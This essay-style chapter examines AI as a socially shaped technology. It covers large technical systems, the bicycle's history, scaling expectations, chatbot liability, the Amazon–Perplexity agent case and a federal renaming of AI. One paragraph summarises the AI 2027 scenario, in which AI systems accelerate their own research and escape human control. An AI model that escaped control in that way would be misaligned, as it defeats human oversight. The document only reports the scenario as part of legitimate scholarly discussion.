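### AI as a large technical system

Vannuccini and Prytkova apply Hughes's framework to AI. Many economists call AI a *general purpose technology*, meaning a single technology, like the electric motor, that improves steadily and is used in most of the economy. Vannuccini and Prytkova disagree, and think AI is more like the internet than a motor because it has no single component of this kind. It depends on algorithms, computing hardware and data, which come from different industries, and progress in one is often delayed until another improves.

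The labels "large technical system" and "general purpose technology" may be less opposed than they seem. Hughes's standard example of a large technical system is electricity, and David's example of a general purpose technology is the dynamo at the centre of that system. But looking at AI as a system draws attention to things that a study of individual adopters would miss, such as who controls the links between the parts.

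In their scheme, the main system builders are the large technology companies, alongside specialist developers, regulators, industry consortia and the low-paid workers who label data and check results. They found several reverse salients in 2021:

- Useful data was scarce, and there were few good markets in which to buy it.
- The standard designs of computer chips did not suit AI.
- Developers built algorithms for one task at a time, so each had a small market and soon became obsolete.
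- Programmers worked with too many incompatible tools.

They also expected AI to develop different styles. For instance, data could become a shared public resource, or a few companies could control most of it. They thought AI was gaining momentum through investment and publicity but could lose it if it fell short of expectations. In the *Journal of Information Technology* version of their paper, *Artificial Intelligence's new clothes*, Vannuccini and Prytkova (2024) more bluntly describe the industry as "rapidly ossifying", along with its imbalances of power.

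### Is supply still the main cause of delay?

One of their claims in 2021 conflicts with David's account of factories. They wrote that delays with general purpose technologies come from demand, because users need time to reorganise and train. With AI, the delays came mostly from supply, because producers had to obtain data, hardware and skilled staff before they had a product worth selling.

That was a reasonable description of AI at the time. A company that wanted software to detect fraud usually needed a vendor to gather examples of fraud, hire scarce specialists and train a model for that one purpose. Only 2.8% of firms were using or testing machine learning in 2017, according to the official US survey they cite.

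The idea that supply is the main limit fits 2026 less well, because developers now train a general model once and rent it to anyone. If supply were still the main limit, people whose work suits the technology equally well should use it about equally often. But in the study by Bick, Blandin and Deming, medical secretaries used generative AI far less than expected from its technical suitability for their work. Most of the obstacles the OECD lists also lie with users.

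Some of the old supply problems have moved to the customer. In 2021 "data" mainly meant the examples that a vendor needed to train its product. Our insurer can now rent a trained model, but the model cannot settle a claim until the insurer has sorted out its own scattered records. The skills needed have also changed, with fewer companies needing a machine-learning specialist and more needing a claims manager who knows when to distrust the agent.

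Supply still limits some uses. Insurers can't adopt an AI agent that reliably handles house-fire claims until someone builds one, and shortages of chips and electricity may limit how much work developers can sell. Patterns of use are also only indirect evidence of whether supply or adoption is holding deployment back. A proper test would measure how long firms wait for a suitable product and how long they then take to adopt it. The evidence so far, though, suggests that AI in most offices resembles the electric motor in 1905, which factories could buy but had not yet reorganized their work around.

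### How far to trust the comparison

Hughes knew how the history of electricity turned out when he picked its reverse salients, the parts that held back the rest of the system. Picking them in advance is much harder, and in hindsight almost any part that somebody improved shortly before a spurt of growth can look like one. Vannuccini and Prytkova's 2021 list of AI's reverse salients allows a small test because they wrote it before chatbots became widespread. They were right that algorithms limited to one task were a serious weakness. But they blamed this on the industry's habit of chasing accuracy with ever larger models, and showed that returns to size were falling on one image recognition test and one language test. Developers then built still larger language models, which turned out to handle a wide range of tasks. The framework helped Vannuccini and Prytkova identify a lagging part, but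 not predict how developers would improve it.

People also disagree about which part is lagging because they want different things from the system. London's electrical engineers said at the time that parish boundaries were an obstacle, while the parishes saw them as the way to keep a monopoly under local control. Similarly, a hospital's rule that a doctor must approve every AI diagnosis could be seen as a reverse salient or a safeguard. Hughes's vocabulary tends to favour the first description because it defines lagging parts relative to the growth of the system.

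The choice of cases also skews this history. Electricity grids, railways and telephone networks all grew enormous, so their histories tend to show that system builders find and solve their critical problems. Supersonic passenger flight had capable engineers and generous government funding, and its problems of noise and fuel cost were well known, yet airlines retired Concorde in 2003 without a successor. Later scholarship has partly filled this gap. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, by Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, adds phases for mature systems that people rebuild, fight over or abandon. But these phases don't show how often a young system with an obvious reverse salient stays stuck, which an AI forecaster would want to know.

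The most common objection is that software needs no new wires. Vannuccini and Prytkova themselves note that AI runs on existing telecommunications networks and the internet. Using existing networks removes one source of delay, but also some political control. London's parishes had power over electricity companies partly because the companies needed permission to dig up their streets, which chatbot providers don't need.

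The need to build wires explains only part of electricity's delay. By the 1900s many factory owners could get electric power but still preferred to keep their drive shafts. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2003) find that electrification was more widely adopted in the United States than information technology, although information technology seemed the more revolutionary technology.

The forty-odd years that factories took to electrify are a poor guide to how long AI will take. David warned in *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of his argument, that the analogy has many limitations if taken literally. A brick factory can last fifty years, and its owner loses a great deal by abandoning it early. Companies replace software much more often, so an insurer could perhaps rebuild its claims department around AI in a few years, if its staff, regulator and customers all accepted the change.

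## How do disputes over a technology shape what it becomes?

Some sociologists think that disagreements like the one between London's electrical engineers and its parishes affect what people build as well as how fast they build it. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, made the best-known case for this view, which they called the social construction of technology. Their main example was the bicycle.

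### The high-wheeled bicycle and its critics

In the 1870s and early 1880s the usual bicycle was the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing, which had a large front wheel and a small rear one. The pedals turned the front wheel directly, so each turn moved the bicycle forward by the wheel's circumference. At one turn a second, a rider reached about 7 miles an hour on a 40-inch wheel and 10 on a 56-inch wheel, so riders who wanted more speed wanted bigger wheels.

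A big wheel also put the rider high up, almost directly above its centre. Hitting a brick or a large stone usually threw an unprepared rider over the handlebars.

Pinch and Bijker studied what the bicycle meant to different people. They define a *relevant social group* as people who all attach the same meanings to a technology, whether or not they belong to an organisation. A fault in a design counts as a problem only if some group sees it as one.

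| Group | What the high-wheeler meant to them | What they did, or what designers did for them |
|---|---|---|
| Young sporting men | A fast machine for the athletic | Larger front wheels, such as the 56-inch Rudge Ordinary of 1892 |
| Elderly men | A dangerous machine | Lower front wheels and saddles set farther back |
| Women | A dangerous machine that they were not supposed to ride | Tricycles, and later low-wheeled bicycles built for women |
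| Opponents of cycling | A nuisance | Throwing stones and pushing sticks into the wheels |

The sporting riders were "young men of means and nerve", including clerks and schoolmasters, and they wanted a bicycle more for sport than for transport. Women faced moral objections as well as physical danger. In 1885 a magazine told a young lady that riding a bicycle was not sinful in itself and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church.

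*Interpretive flexibility* means that different groups can see different uses and faults in the same technology. Pinch and Bijker argue that groups can differ even over whether it works. They quote the sociologist Michael Mulkay, who said it was easy to show that the social meaning of television varies, but much harder to show that what counts as a *working* television varies too. They think the bicycle is an example of this second kind of variation. A high-wheeler that worked well for a racer did not work for a cautious man of sixty, and the two views led designers to build different machines.

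Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879, which had a lower front wheel than the high-wheeler and a chain driving the rear wheel, was a commercial failure. Meanwhile, manufacturers were selling some of the modified high-wheelers that now look like dead ends. Someone choosing a bicycle in 1880 would have had little reason to think that Lawson's was the design of the future, even though a conventional history runs from the high-wheeler through the Bicyclette to the modern bicycle.

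### From a comfortable tyre to a fast one

Bicycles with small wheels shook their riders badly, and John Boyd Dunlop promoted air-filled tyres as a solution. Three groups disliked them. Sporting cyclists on high-wheelers did not think they had a vibration problem. The public found the fat tyres comical, and messenger boys laughed at them in the street. Most engineers expected the tyres to leak and to slip on muddy roads, and one reviewer of a cycle exhibition thought their ugliness alone would keep them out of general use. Many manufacturers put springs in the frame or saddle instead.

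Then a racing cyclist tried air tyres on a track. The spectators laughed until the bicycle outpaced all its rivals. Race organisers soon had to give high-wheelers a large head start over low-wheeled bicycles with air tyres, and eventually no serious racer rode anything else. Sporting cyclists and the public never agreed that vibration was a problem, but they accepted the tyre because it solved a different one, how to go as fast as possible.

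*Closure* is the point at which people stop disputing what a technology is and take one version for granted. Pinch and Bijker call the air tyre's success closure by redefinition of the problem. They contrast it with rhetorical closure, in which somebody persuades a group that its problem has gone away. For example, an advertisement for the Facile, a modified high-wheeler, promised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position were hazards. Both kinds of closure depend on the group believing that its problem is solved.

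Their account of the tyre leaves out how the engineers came to accept it, which they say is another story. The engineers had the most technical objections, and a full explanation would need to cover what happened to those objections.

The safety bicycle took nineteen years to settle, from 1879 to 1898. By then the name alone was enough to indicate a bicycle with low wheels, a chain to the rear wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres. Those years were spent partly on engineering and partly on working out whom the bicycle was for. Closure can also be reversed. Sprung frames lost to the air tyre in the 1890s but returned a century later on mountain bikes, which Rosen analyses with the same concepts in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*.

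### Money, governments and earlier machines

Pinch and Bijker said less about where a group's preferences come from, or why only some groups can get their preferred design built. A broader approach, *social shaping*, holds that social choices and interests affect a technology's design and use, and are affected by them in turn. Edge, one of its founders in Britain, counts economic, cultural, political and organisational factors as social, and argues that people make choices throughout innovation. Williams and Edge, reviewing the field, see much of its strength in the diversity of its work.

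MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in their *Introductory essay* to a collection on social shaping, accept that technological determinism is partly true, because technology does affect how people live together. They reject its claim that technology changes by itself and affects society from outside. They think this belief encourages people to ask how to adapt to new technology and to forget that they could influence it.

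Existing technology is one of the forces they describe. After the Second World War, American and Soviet engineers both took the German V-2 missile as their model. The Americans had captured missiles and most of the design team, and the Soviets built careful replicas. The two countries still developed significantly different missiles, so the V-2 did not determine their later designs.

Economic incentives matter too, and they depend on how a society is organised. Soviet factory managers earned their rewards by meeting short-term production targets, so stopping to install new equipment was a risk. In 1965 reformers tied the rewards more closely to profit. But innovation slowed, because officials still set the prices and the most profitable products were often old ones whose costs had fallen far below their official price.

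The clearest example of the state's influence comes from the chemical industry. The German company I. G. Farben learned to combine chemicals with hydrogen at high pressure, first to make ammonia, then wood alcohol and finally petrol from coal. The American company Du Pont took the first two steps but not the third. Germany's government wanted to be independent of imported raw materials in wartime, whereas the United States had plenty of oil. The comparison shows that the third step did not follow inevitably from the first two, although it cannot isolate the effect of government policy.

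Governments that fund a technology don't always get the version they wanted. The US military wanted smaller components, and it supported semiconductor electronics when they were still worse than valves by most commercial standards. But the integrated circuit, which eventually succeeded, was not the approach the military had preferred. MacKenzie and Wajcman conclude that a single force almost never dominates the social shaping of technology, and that physical constraints often make it hard for people to get what they want.

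### When developers follow a path because they expect others to

Large systems gain momentum from money already spent, but expectations can steer a technology before anyone has spent much on it. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, argues that belief in a technology's future success can help cause that success. Inventors work on the technology, investors fund it and customers buy it because they expect it to succeed. This improves the technology, which seems to confirm their expectations. Similarly, in a bank run, a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can ruin it by making enough depositors withdraw their money.

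Adoption then strengthens the effect, because a widely used technology attracts more research and its users gain more experience, while its rivals stagnate. MacKenzie therefore suggests that some technologies may be best because they have triumphed, rather than the reverse. An example is the laser gyroscope, which uses light instead of a spinning wheel to measure how an aircraft turns. According to a review in Books & Culture, MacKenzie's book finds that the device came to dominate aircraft navigation largely through a self-fulfilling prophecy, although it was not intrinsically better than its competitors.

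A better-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on the most advanced microchips. MacKenzie argues that the law does more than describe past progress, because companies use it to decide what to develop next.

An example with made-up numbers shows how this could work. Suppose that developing the next chip on schedule costs a company $10 million. It earns $15 million if the rest of the industry also keeps to the schedule, because suppliers will have the right machinery ready and customers will have written software that needs faster chips. It earns only $4 million if the others fall behind. If the company thinks the probability that the others will keep up is *p*, its expected earnings are 15*p* + 4(1 − *p*) million dollars, which exceed the cost when *p* is above about 55%. The companies' shared expectation is therefore self-fulfilling. If they all put the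 probability at 80%, they all invest and the schedule holds, but if they all put it at 30%, none of them invests and the schedule fails.

In *Promising Technology* (1993), Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of innovation, described how promises about a technology become requirements. Researchers who see a technical opportunity promise results to win support. Once funders and other researchers put the promise on their agendas, it acquires targets and deadlines. Researchers who miss a target have to explain why, even if the original promise was little more than a guess. The promise also protects the work for a while, since funders who have accepted it will tolerate poor early results.

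AI researchers have felt this pressure to promise. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, reports interviews with 25 specialists in Britain, most of them conducted before the chatbot boom. The specialists complained that hype could harm their research by raising expectations they couldn't meet, but many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to get funding. So researchers may contribute to expectations they don't fully believe, which makes widespread optimism weaker evidence than it appears.

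### Does the belief in computing power make itself true?

Many AI developers believe that training models with more computing power will produce better AI. Part of this belief has the same structure as Moore's law. A developer may buy more chips because it expects its competitors to do so and fears falling behind. Chip designers then improve the hardware for the kind of model everyone is building, students learn to work on it, and other methods get less money and attention. (The sums invested are now very large.)

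However, the belief also rests on a measured result that does not depend on what other companies think. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured how badly they predicted text. When they divided the total computation, *C*, sensibly between a larger model and more training, the prediction error was roughly proportional to *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>. Ten times as much computation therefore reduced the error by about 11%.

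It helps to separate three claims:

- More computation reduces a model's prediction error, which is a fact about the technology that experiments can test.
- Developers will be able to obtain ten times more computation, which depends heavily on whether investors and suppliers expect it to pay off.
- A lower prediction error makes a model more useful, which depends partly on what the model can now do and partly on what its users want.

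Benchmarks have influenced opinion on the third claim much as racing influenced opinion on the air tyre, by giving doubters a result they can see. But Pinch and Bijker pointed out that a bicycle's speed in a race might not match its speed on ordinary roads. Similarly, a model's test score might not match its performance in an office.

The technology must therefore deliver a visible improvement at each step, before investors have to pay for the next one. In the chip example, if harder physics cut the most a company could earn from $15 million to $9 million, no company would invest $10 million, however confident it was that the others would. Language models have so far improved visibly at each step, despite the signs of falling returns that Vannuccini and Prytkova saw in 2021.

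Enthusiasm for AI could not sustain funding without results. Galanos describes how investors lost trust in the mid-1970s and again in the early 1990s, after grand promises went unfulfilled. Researchers call these periods "AI winters", but Galanos adds that work on particular applications continued through both, so the name exaggerates how much stopped.

Expectations can also affect the pace of a trend without stopping it. MacKenzie and Wajcman note that Moore's law first described a doubling every year, then every 18 months. That change cuts growth over a decade from about a thousandfold to about a hundredfold. The industry still believed in steady doubling but had to accept a slower rate.

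The success of large models shows that the people who shared a belief in them were backing something that worked, unlike the airlines and governments that believed in supersonic travel. It does not show that large models were the best route to capable AI, because nobody gave a different method the same money and talent for as many years.

### Groups with no voice

The political theorist Langdon Winner attacked the social construction of technology approach in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993). One of his objections was that it studies the groups that take part in a dispute and overlooks those with no voice in it, including people deliberately kept out. It may also miss choices that are never debated because powerful people have no interest in raising them.

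The air tyre is an example, though not one that Winner used. Demand for tyres helped drive the rubber boom of the 1890s. In the Congo, agents of King Leopold II's regime forced villagers to collect wild rubber, and killed or mutilated many people. Probably few of those villagers had ever seen a bicycle. Pinch and Bijker's first test for a relevant group is whether the technology has any meaning for its members, so an analyst following their method could leave out the people who suffered most from the tyre's success.

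One reply is to look harder for groups. Pinch and Bijker did include opponents of cycling and women who were not supposed to ride, so their method isn't limited to buyers and engineers. But a researcher who starts from the surviving records of a dispute will mostly find people who were able to join it. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, offer a more thorough solution by adding ideas from political economy and the sociology of organisations to explain how social structures influence the design of technology. Viard, Gornet and Delarue (2023), in *Interpretive Flexibility in Data Science and Artificial Intelligence*, similarly warn that, in AI, closure may follow existing divisions of power if designers do not consider different groups early on.

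Winner's other main complaint was that the approach explains how a technology came about but neglects its effects on people. Brey replies in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* that these theories do account for technology's effects, though often only implicitly, because a technology reflects the choices that produced it. This is a fair defence of the theory, but an implicit account is little help to someone deciding whether to allow a technology.

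Those effects are hard to predict, even for Winner. In an earlier essay, he argued that relying on plutonium for energy could increase pressure for state surveillance to prevent theft, and so erode civil liberties. MacKenzie and Wajcman observed in 1999 that the modest amount of nuclear fuel recycling up to then had not led to such restrictions. They still put the essay first in their collection because they agreed that a society adopting a technology may be committing itself to much more than it realises.

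### How much the technology itself decides

Other critics think the approach understates material limits. Leonardi and Barley (2010), in *What's Under Construction Here?*, make this argument about research on technology in organisations. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers thought that a firm's production technology largely determined its structure. Later studies found that identical technologies had different effects in different organisations, so researchers turned to how people interpret and use technology. Leonardi and Barley accept those findings but say researchers have overreacted by playing down both the physical properties of technology and the power of the people who introduce it.

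The history of the bicycle suggests that a technology's performance limits how people can redefine it. The air tyre won over the racing crowd because it was faster. Had it lost races, its supporters could not have redefined it as a racing tyre. Similarly, the chain drive, with the right gears, let a small wheel travel as far as a large one for each turn of the pedals. Speed was then no longer a reason to ride a high-wheeler, whatever its admirers felt.

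A defender of Pinch and Bijker could answer that speed decided the dispute only because racers cared about it and spectators accepted the track as a fair test. If cyclists had cared only about avoiding mud, the same tyre might have lost. The approach also doesn't require anyone to believe that every design works equally well. MacKenzie asks historians to suspend judgement on whether the winning technology was intrinsically superior, to guard against hindsight, but also says that widely shared expectations can fail for physical reasons.

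Disputes probably shape some technologies more than others. The properties of steel and rubber limited bicycle makers to a few workable designs, whereas a developer can sell the same language model as a tutor, a programming tool or a claims agent with fairly small changes. Disputes over what AI is for may therefore influence the product more than disputes over the bicycle did, and may take longer to settle.

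## What do different groups take AI to be, and what turns on it?

People disagree about what AI is, both in general and in specific cases. Their general views affect what they worry about and what they fund. Courts have to answer the narrower questions, such as whether software that shops on a website is a customer or an intruder.

### Electricity, superintelligence or bureaucracy?

Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, with large effects that arrive slowly.

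*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, forecasts superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the scenario, companies use AI to speed up AI research, each system helps to build a better one, and within a few years the systems begin to escape human control. Rivalry between the United States and China makes it easier for them to escape, because each side wants to use AI to win.

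The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi offer a third reading in *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They define a social technology as a systematic way of reorganising relationships among people, such as a market, a bureaucracy or a democracy. A market price, for example, condenses the knowledge of thousands of strangers into one number, so a baker who sees the price of flour rise will use less of it without ever learning that a harvest failed. A bureaucracy also condenses information when it sorts people into categories such as "self-employed".

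On this view, language models do the same for writing. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application. That person is drawing on the work of thousands of earlier applicants, and of the people whom developers paid to rate the model's answers, even though they seem to be dealing with a machine.

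| Reading of AI | What it makes people look at | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Like electricity | Slow adoption, changes to work, preparing for accidents | What the social effects will be, and how AI differs from earlier machines |
| A coming superintelligence | Control of AI systems, what laboratories do with them, the race between countries | Disruption short of catastrophe |
| Like markets and bureaucracies | Who gains and who loses, whose writing the models draw on, whether culture becomes more uniform | What AI systems do without a person directing each step, and uses in science |

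Some entries in the last column are rivals' complaints. *Understanding AI as a social technology*, an essay in Farrell's newsletter Programmable Mutter, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor have few specific arguments about AI's social consequences. They answer that such consequences emerge from complex interactions between people and technology, as they did with cars and social media, so nobody can work them out from the technology alone. The essay also quotes Ethan Zuckerman, who sympathises with Narayanan and Kapoor but worries that the word "normal" implies that AI will behave in ways people already understand. Farrell thinks readers persuaded by *AI 2027* will regard ordinary social upheaval as trivial, because they doubt that people will still exist in a few decades.

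Farrell's reading has a weakness too. In March 2025 Farrell and colleagues wrote that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents, and that adding data and computing power would not change this. Developers now build the same kind of model into software that logs in to people's accounts and buys things. The paper's comparison with a library catalogue does not fit such software very well. A defender could reply that markets and bureaucracies also act on the world without having minds, so an agent that places orders may still be a social technology. But the defender would then have to explain more about what such systems do by themselves, which the other two readings already cover.

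Suppose a government has money for one new AI agency. An official who thinks of AI as similar to electricity might set it up to help hospitals and small firms adopt AI safely. An official who expects superintelligence would probably have it inspect AI laboratories. An official who thinks of AI as similar to markets and bureaucracies might first look at the bargain between writers and AI companies because, as Farrell and colleagues point out, those who produce information and those who distribute it each profit when the other is paid less.

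None of these readings has displaced the others, but the expectation of superintelligence has had the clearest effect on organisations. It partly explains why OpenAI and Anthropic were set up as they were. According to Farrell, OpenAI's founders made it a non-profit because, they said, commercial incentives might lead developers to take risks that could end in human extinction, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI because they thought it was becoming greedy and careless. Farrell is a critic of the idea of superintelligence and relies partly on what the founders said about their own motives.

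### Is a chatbot's answer a product or speech?

A narrower dispute is over what a chatbot's maker has sold. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversation with chatbots that play fictional people on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, and Google.

Garcia's lawyers described the app as a defective product, unsafe for children. The company described the chatbot's output as speech that its users had a constitutional right to receive, as they do with books and video games. The choice affects whether a company must pay substantial damages. A company that sells a defective product may owe them even if it was careful, whereas the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits when courts can hold people liable for speech.

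American courts had drawn this line before, in cases about printed information. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and eating the wrong ones. A federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in the book were not a product, so the publisher was not liable under product liability law. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and compared such a chart to a compass. A chatbot produces sentences, like a book, but people also use it as an instrument, like a chart, and its maker designs how it responds to each user.

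In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. She also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. This left the question open, although some people read it as a ruling that the output is not speech.

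The parties in Garcia's case agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard it. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, so lawyers in later cases can still argue for either meaning. The ruling probably still had practical effects, because a company that fails to get a case dismissed faces disclosure of its documents and possibly a trial, which gives it more reason to settle. In November 2025, Character Technologies also stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. By then it was facing other lawsuits and pressure from regulators, so the change can't be attributed to the ruling alone.

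### Does an agent enter a website as its user?

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. Users can ask the Assistant to find a product on Amazon and buy it through their own accounts. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to do this, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a distinct "user-agent string", the short text that identifies a browser to a website. A distinct string would have allowed Amazon to recognise the Assistant and block it.

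Amazon saw Perplexity's AI shopping assistant as an outsider. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (31 October 2025), the company accused Perplexity of covertly intruding into its store and told it to stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. Perplexity saw the assistant as the customer's representative. It argued, as quoted in AI Central's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity Over AI Shopping Assistant*, that an agent differs from a bot that gathers data from websites because it uses a person's own login, works only when that person asks and acts only for that person. Perplexity said that software used to be a tool like a wrench, but that it "is also becoming labor: an assistant, an employee, an agent".

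Each company's view of the agent suited its business. Amazon sells prominent placement in its search results, and TTNews' *Amazon Demands Perplexity Stop AI Tool's Purchasing Ability* notes that an agent could bypass it. Perplexity would have struggled to sell a shopping assistant that the largest online store blocked.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal act makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation. Precedent favoured Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes the 2016 case *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a website can shut out another company even if users have willingly given that company their passwords. On 9 March 2026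 a district court followed this reasoning and ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, in the court's view, Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if it had the customer's. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold a week later, before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

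On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. Its decision depended on who was visiting Amazon. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the judges' description of how the Assistant works. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. In their words, quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called this the right conclusion on both legal and technical grounds.

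Perplexity won because the court saw its software as something close to a tool, like a wrench, even though Perplexity had said software was becoming more than that. If the judges had taken the comparison with an employee literally, they would have had to ask whose employee the Assistant was, since it takes instructions from both the user and Perplexity.

The judges limited their ruling to the meaning of "access" in this law and on these facts, and said that Perplexity might still be liable under other laws for what the Assistant does. They also noted that Amazon can set terms of service for its own customers, so it could presumably forbid them to use agents. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman adds that a developer that does enough of the work itself might legally count as the visitor, though how much is enough is undefined. That gives developers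 a reason to run agents on the user's own computer, since a court might rule differently on an agent that visits a shop from the developer's data centre.

Yona (2026) reports that Amazon asked the full court on 18 August to rehear the case. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit goes back to the district court.

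Ten days later Amazon blocked Meta's new Muse agent from its site, citing security, privacy and transparency, after asking Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant altogether (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. The Ninth Circuit had decided only that Perplexity was probably not breaking the law against hacking, and had not ordered Amazon to admit anyone's agent.

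So under one law in one part of the country, an agent like Comet's is its user's tool. In practice, whether agents can shop on Amazon now depends more on whether Amazon can detect them, so the choice to send or withhold an identifying line of text matters as much as the ruling.

### "Super Intelligence" on a survey form

In September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), explains that the order did not change the legal definition. *AI 2027* uses the new term for machines beyond human ability, while the government now applies it to everything from those machines down to voice recognition.

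The Census Bureau's survey of AI use by businesses was one of the documents affected. From 19 October the Bureau asked businesses whether they had used "Super Intelligence or SI" in any of their functions, with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. Willison compares the two versions and shows that the Bureau also replaced examples of kinds of technology, such as machine learning and natural language processing, with examples of uses, including "generative SI for marketing, product design, or coding" and forecasting or pricing.

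A business that had never heard of SI, or thought it meant something more advanced than a chatbot, might have answered no, but few seem to have done so.

Reported use had been rising by about 0.3 percentage points a round in Kent Applied's figures. At that rate, it would have been about 24.9% and 25.2% in the first two rounds under the new wording. It was 24.2% and 25.0%, and sampling error alone could explain shortfalls of 0.7 and 0.2 points. The new examples may also have hidden an effect of the new name. "Super Intelligence" could have put some managers off saying yes, while others said yes because the form now listed something they do, such as using a chatbot for marketing. Two rounds of data aren't enough to separate the effect of the name from that of the examples.

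Broadening the survey's question in November 2025 affected measured use much more than the 2026 change did. The broader question also counted simple tasks such as drafting emails, which the Census Bureau says the original question was not about. In 2026 the Bureau mostly changed what it called the activities, and it told respondents in a bracketed note that the subject was the same.

Even a harmless change of name makes trends harder for researchers to track. Kent Applied starts a separate line on its chart at the rewording because the figures before and after it may not be comparable. If reported AI use rises or falls sharply in the next few months, economists will have to ask how much of the change comes from the new wording.

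### When a name matters, and when use comes first

These cases suggest that a name matters most when an existing rule attaches consequences to it. The law against hacking applies to whoever accesses a computer, so deciding that the user was the one accessing it removed the basis for the court order against Perplexity. Calling an app a product brings it under product law, which existed long before chatbots. No permit, tax or penalty in these cases depended on whether a company used the term "Super Intelligence" or "AI". The renaming order changed official vocabulary and interrupted a statistical series, but there is little sign that it changed what businesses did.

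A legislator who later wants special rules for AI systems beyond human ability would have to find another word for them, or explain at length which kind of Super Intelligence the bill covers.

The meanings that groups attach to AI seem to do more than express their interests. Amazon would probably have opposed shopping agents whatever anyone called them, because it wanted to keep its advertising income and its direct relationship with customers. But those interests do not explain why Amazon lost. A much smaller company persuaded the judges to accept a description that Amazon rejected, and the district court had shown that they could have chosen the opposite one.

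Widespread use can also settle what people take a technology to be. According to McCarthy, the Ninth Circuit's judges worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal charges, and the rapid adoption of agents made them more cautious about accepting it. They also wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". The same process helps explain the Census results, since most managers had used AI, or at least heard of it, long before the government renamed it.

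Companies that sell a technology have an advantage in defining it, because they decide what people get to use. In *Methodology, legend, and rhetoric*, Eynon and Young (2020) applied the social construction of technology to AI in adult education, using 34 interviews in universities, business and government. They found that each group understood AI differently, and argued that commercial practice had the most power. Their study predates ChatGPT and covers one field, but the pattern fits shopping agents, which Perplexity and Meta released before anyone had settled whether a visit by an agent counts as the user's or the company's.

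However, widespread use does not settle every dispute. Hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots by the time Judge Conway had to consider whether a chatbot's output was speech, and the question was still open. People can use a chatbot every day without deciding who should pay when it contributes to a death. Custom may settle what a technology is for, but a court or legislature usually has to decide who bears its losses.

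## Why does access to capable AI not turn directly into more output?

A company can give every employee a capable AI model and still produce no more than before. Most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no change in productivity from AI. One reason is that fitting a model into an organisation takes time and money. Another is that speeding up part of a process helps only until another part becomes the bottleneck.

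### Fitting a model into an organisation

*Integration* is the work of connecting a model to an organisation's data, software, rules and staff, and most of it happens after the purchase. At the insurer with the claims agent, engineers would probably start with the data. When a claim arrives, the agent has to find the right policy, but the motor system may list a customer as J. Smith and the home system as Jane Smith-Jones, with no shared ID number. Somebody has to match the records and decide what to do with those that don't match.

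Changing records in an old system is harder than reading them. An insurance claims database from the 1990s may accept new entries only through a screen designed for a clerk, and may update its totals only overnight. An AI agent that pays two claims on one policy in the same afternoon could then exceed the policy's limit without warning.

The insurer also has to write down what its experienced adjusters know. Asking them for their rules yields little, because people often can't state the rules they follow. Having several adjusters decide the same fifty old claims and then explain the decisions they disagree on may work better. Some disagreements will reveal knowledge that only one adjuster has. Others will show that the company never had a single policy, so a manager has to choose one before the agent can apply it.

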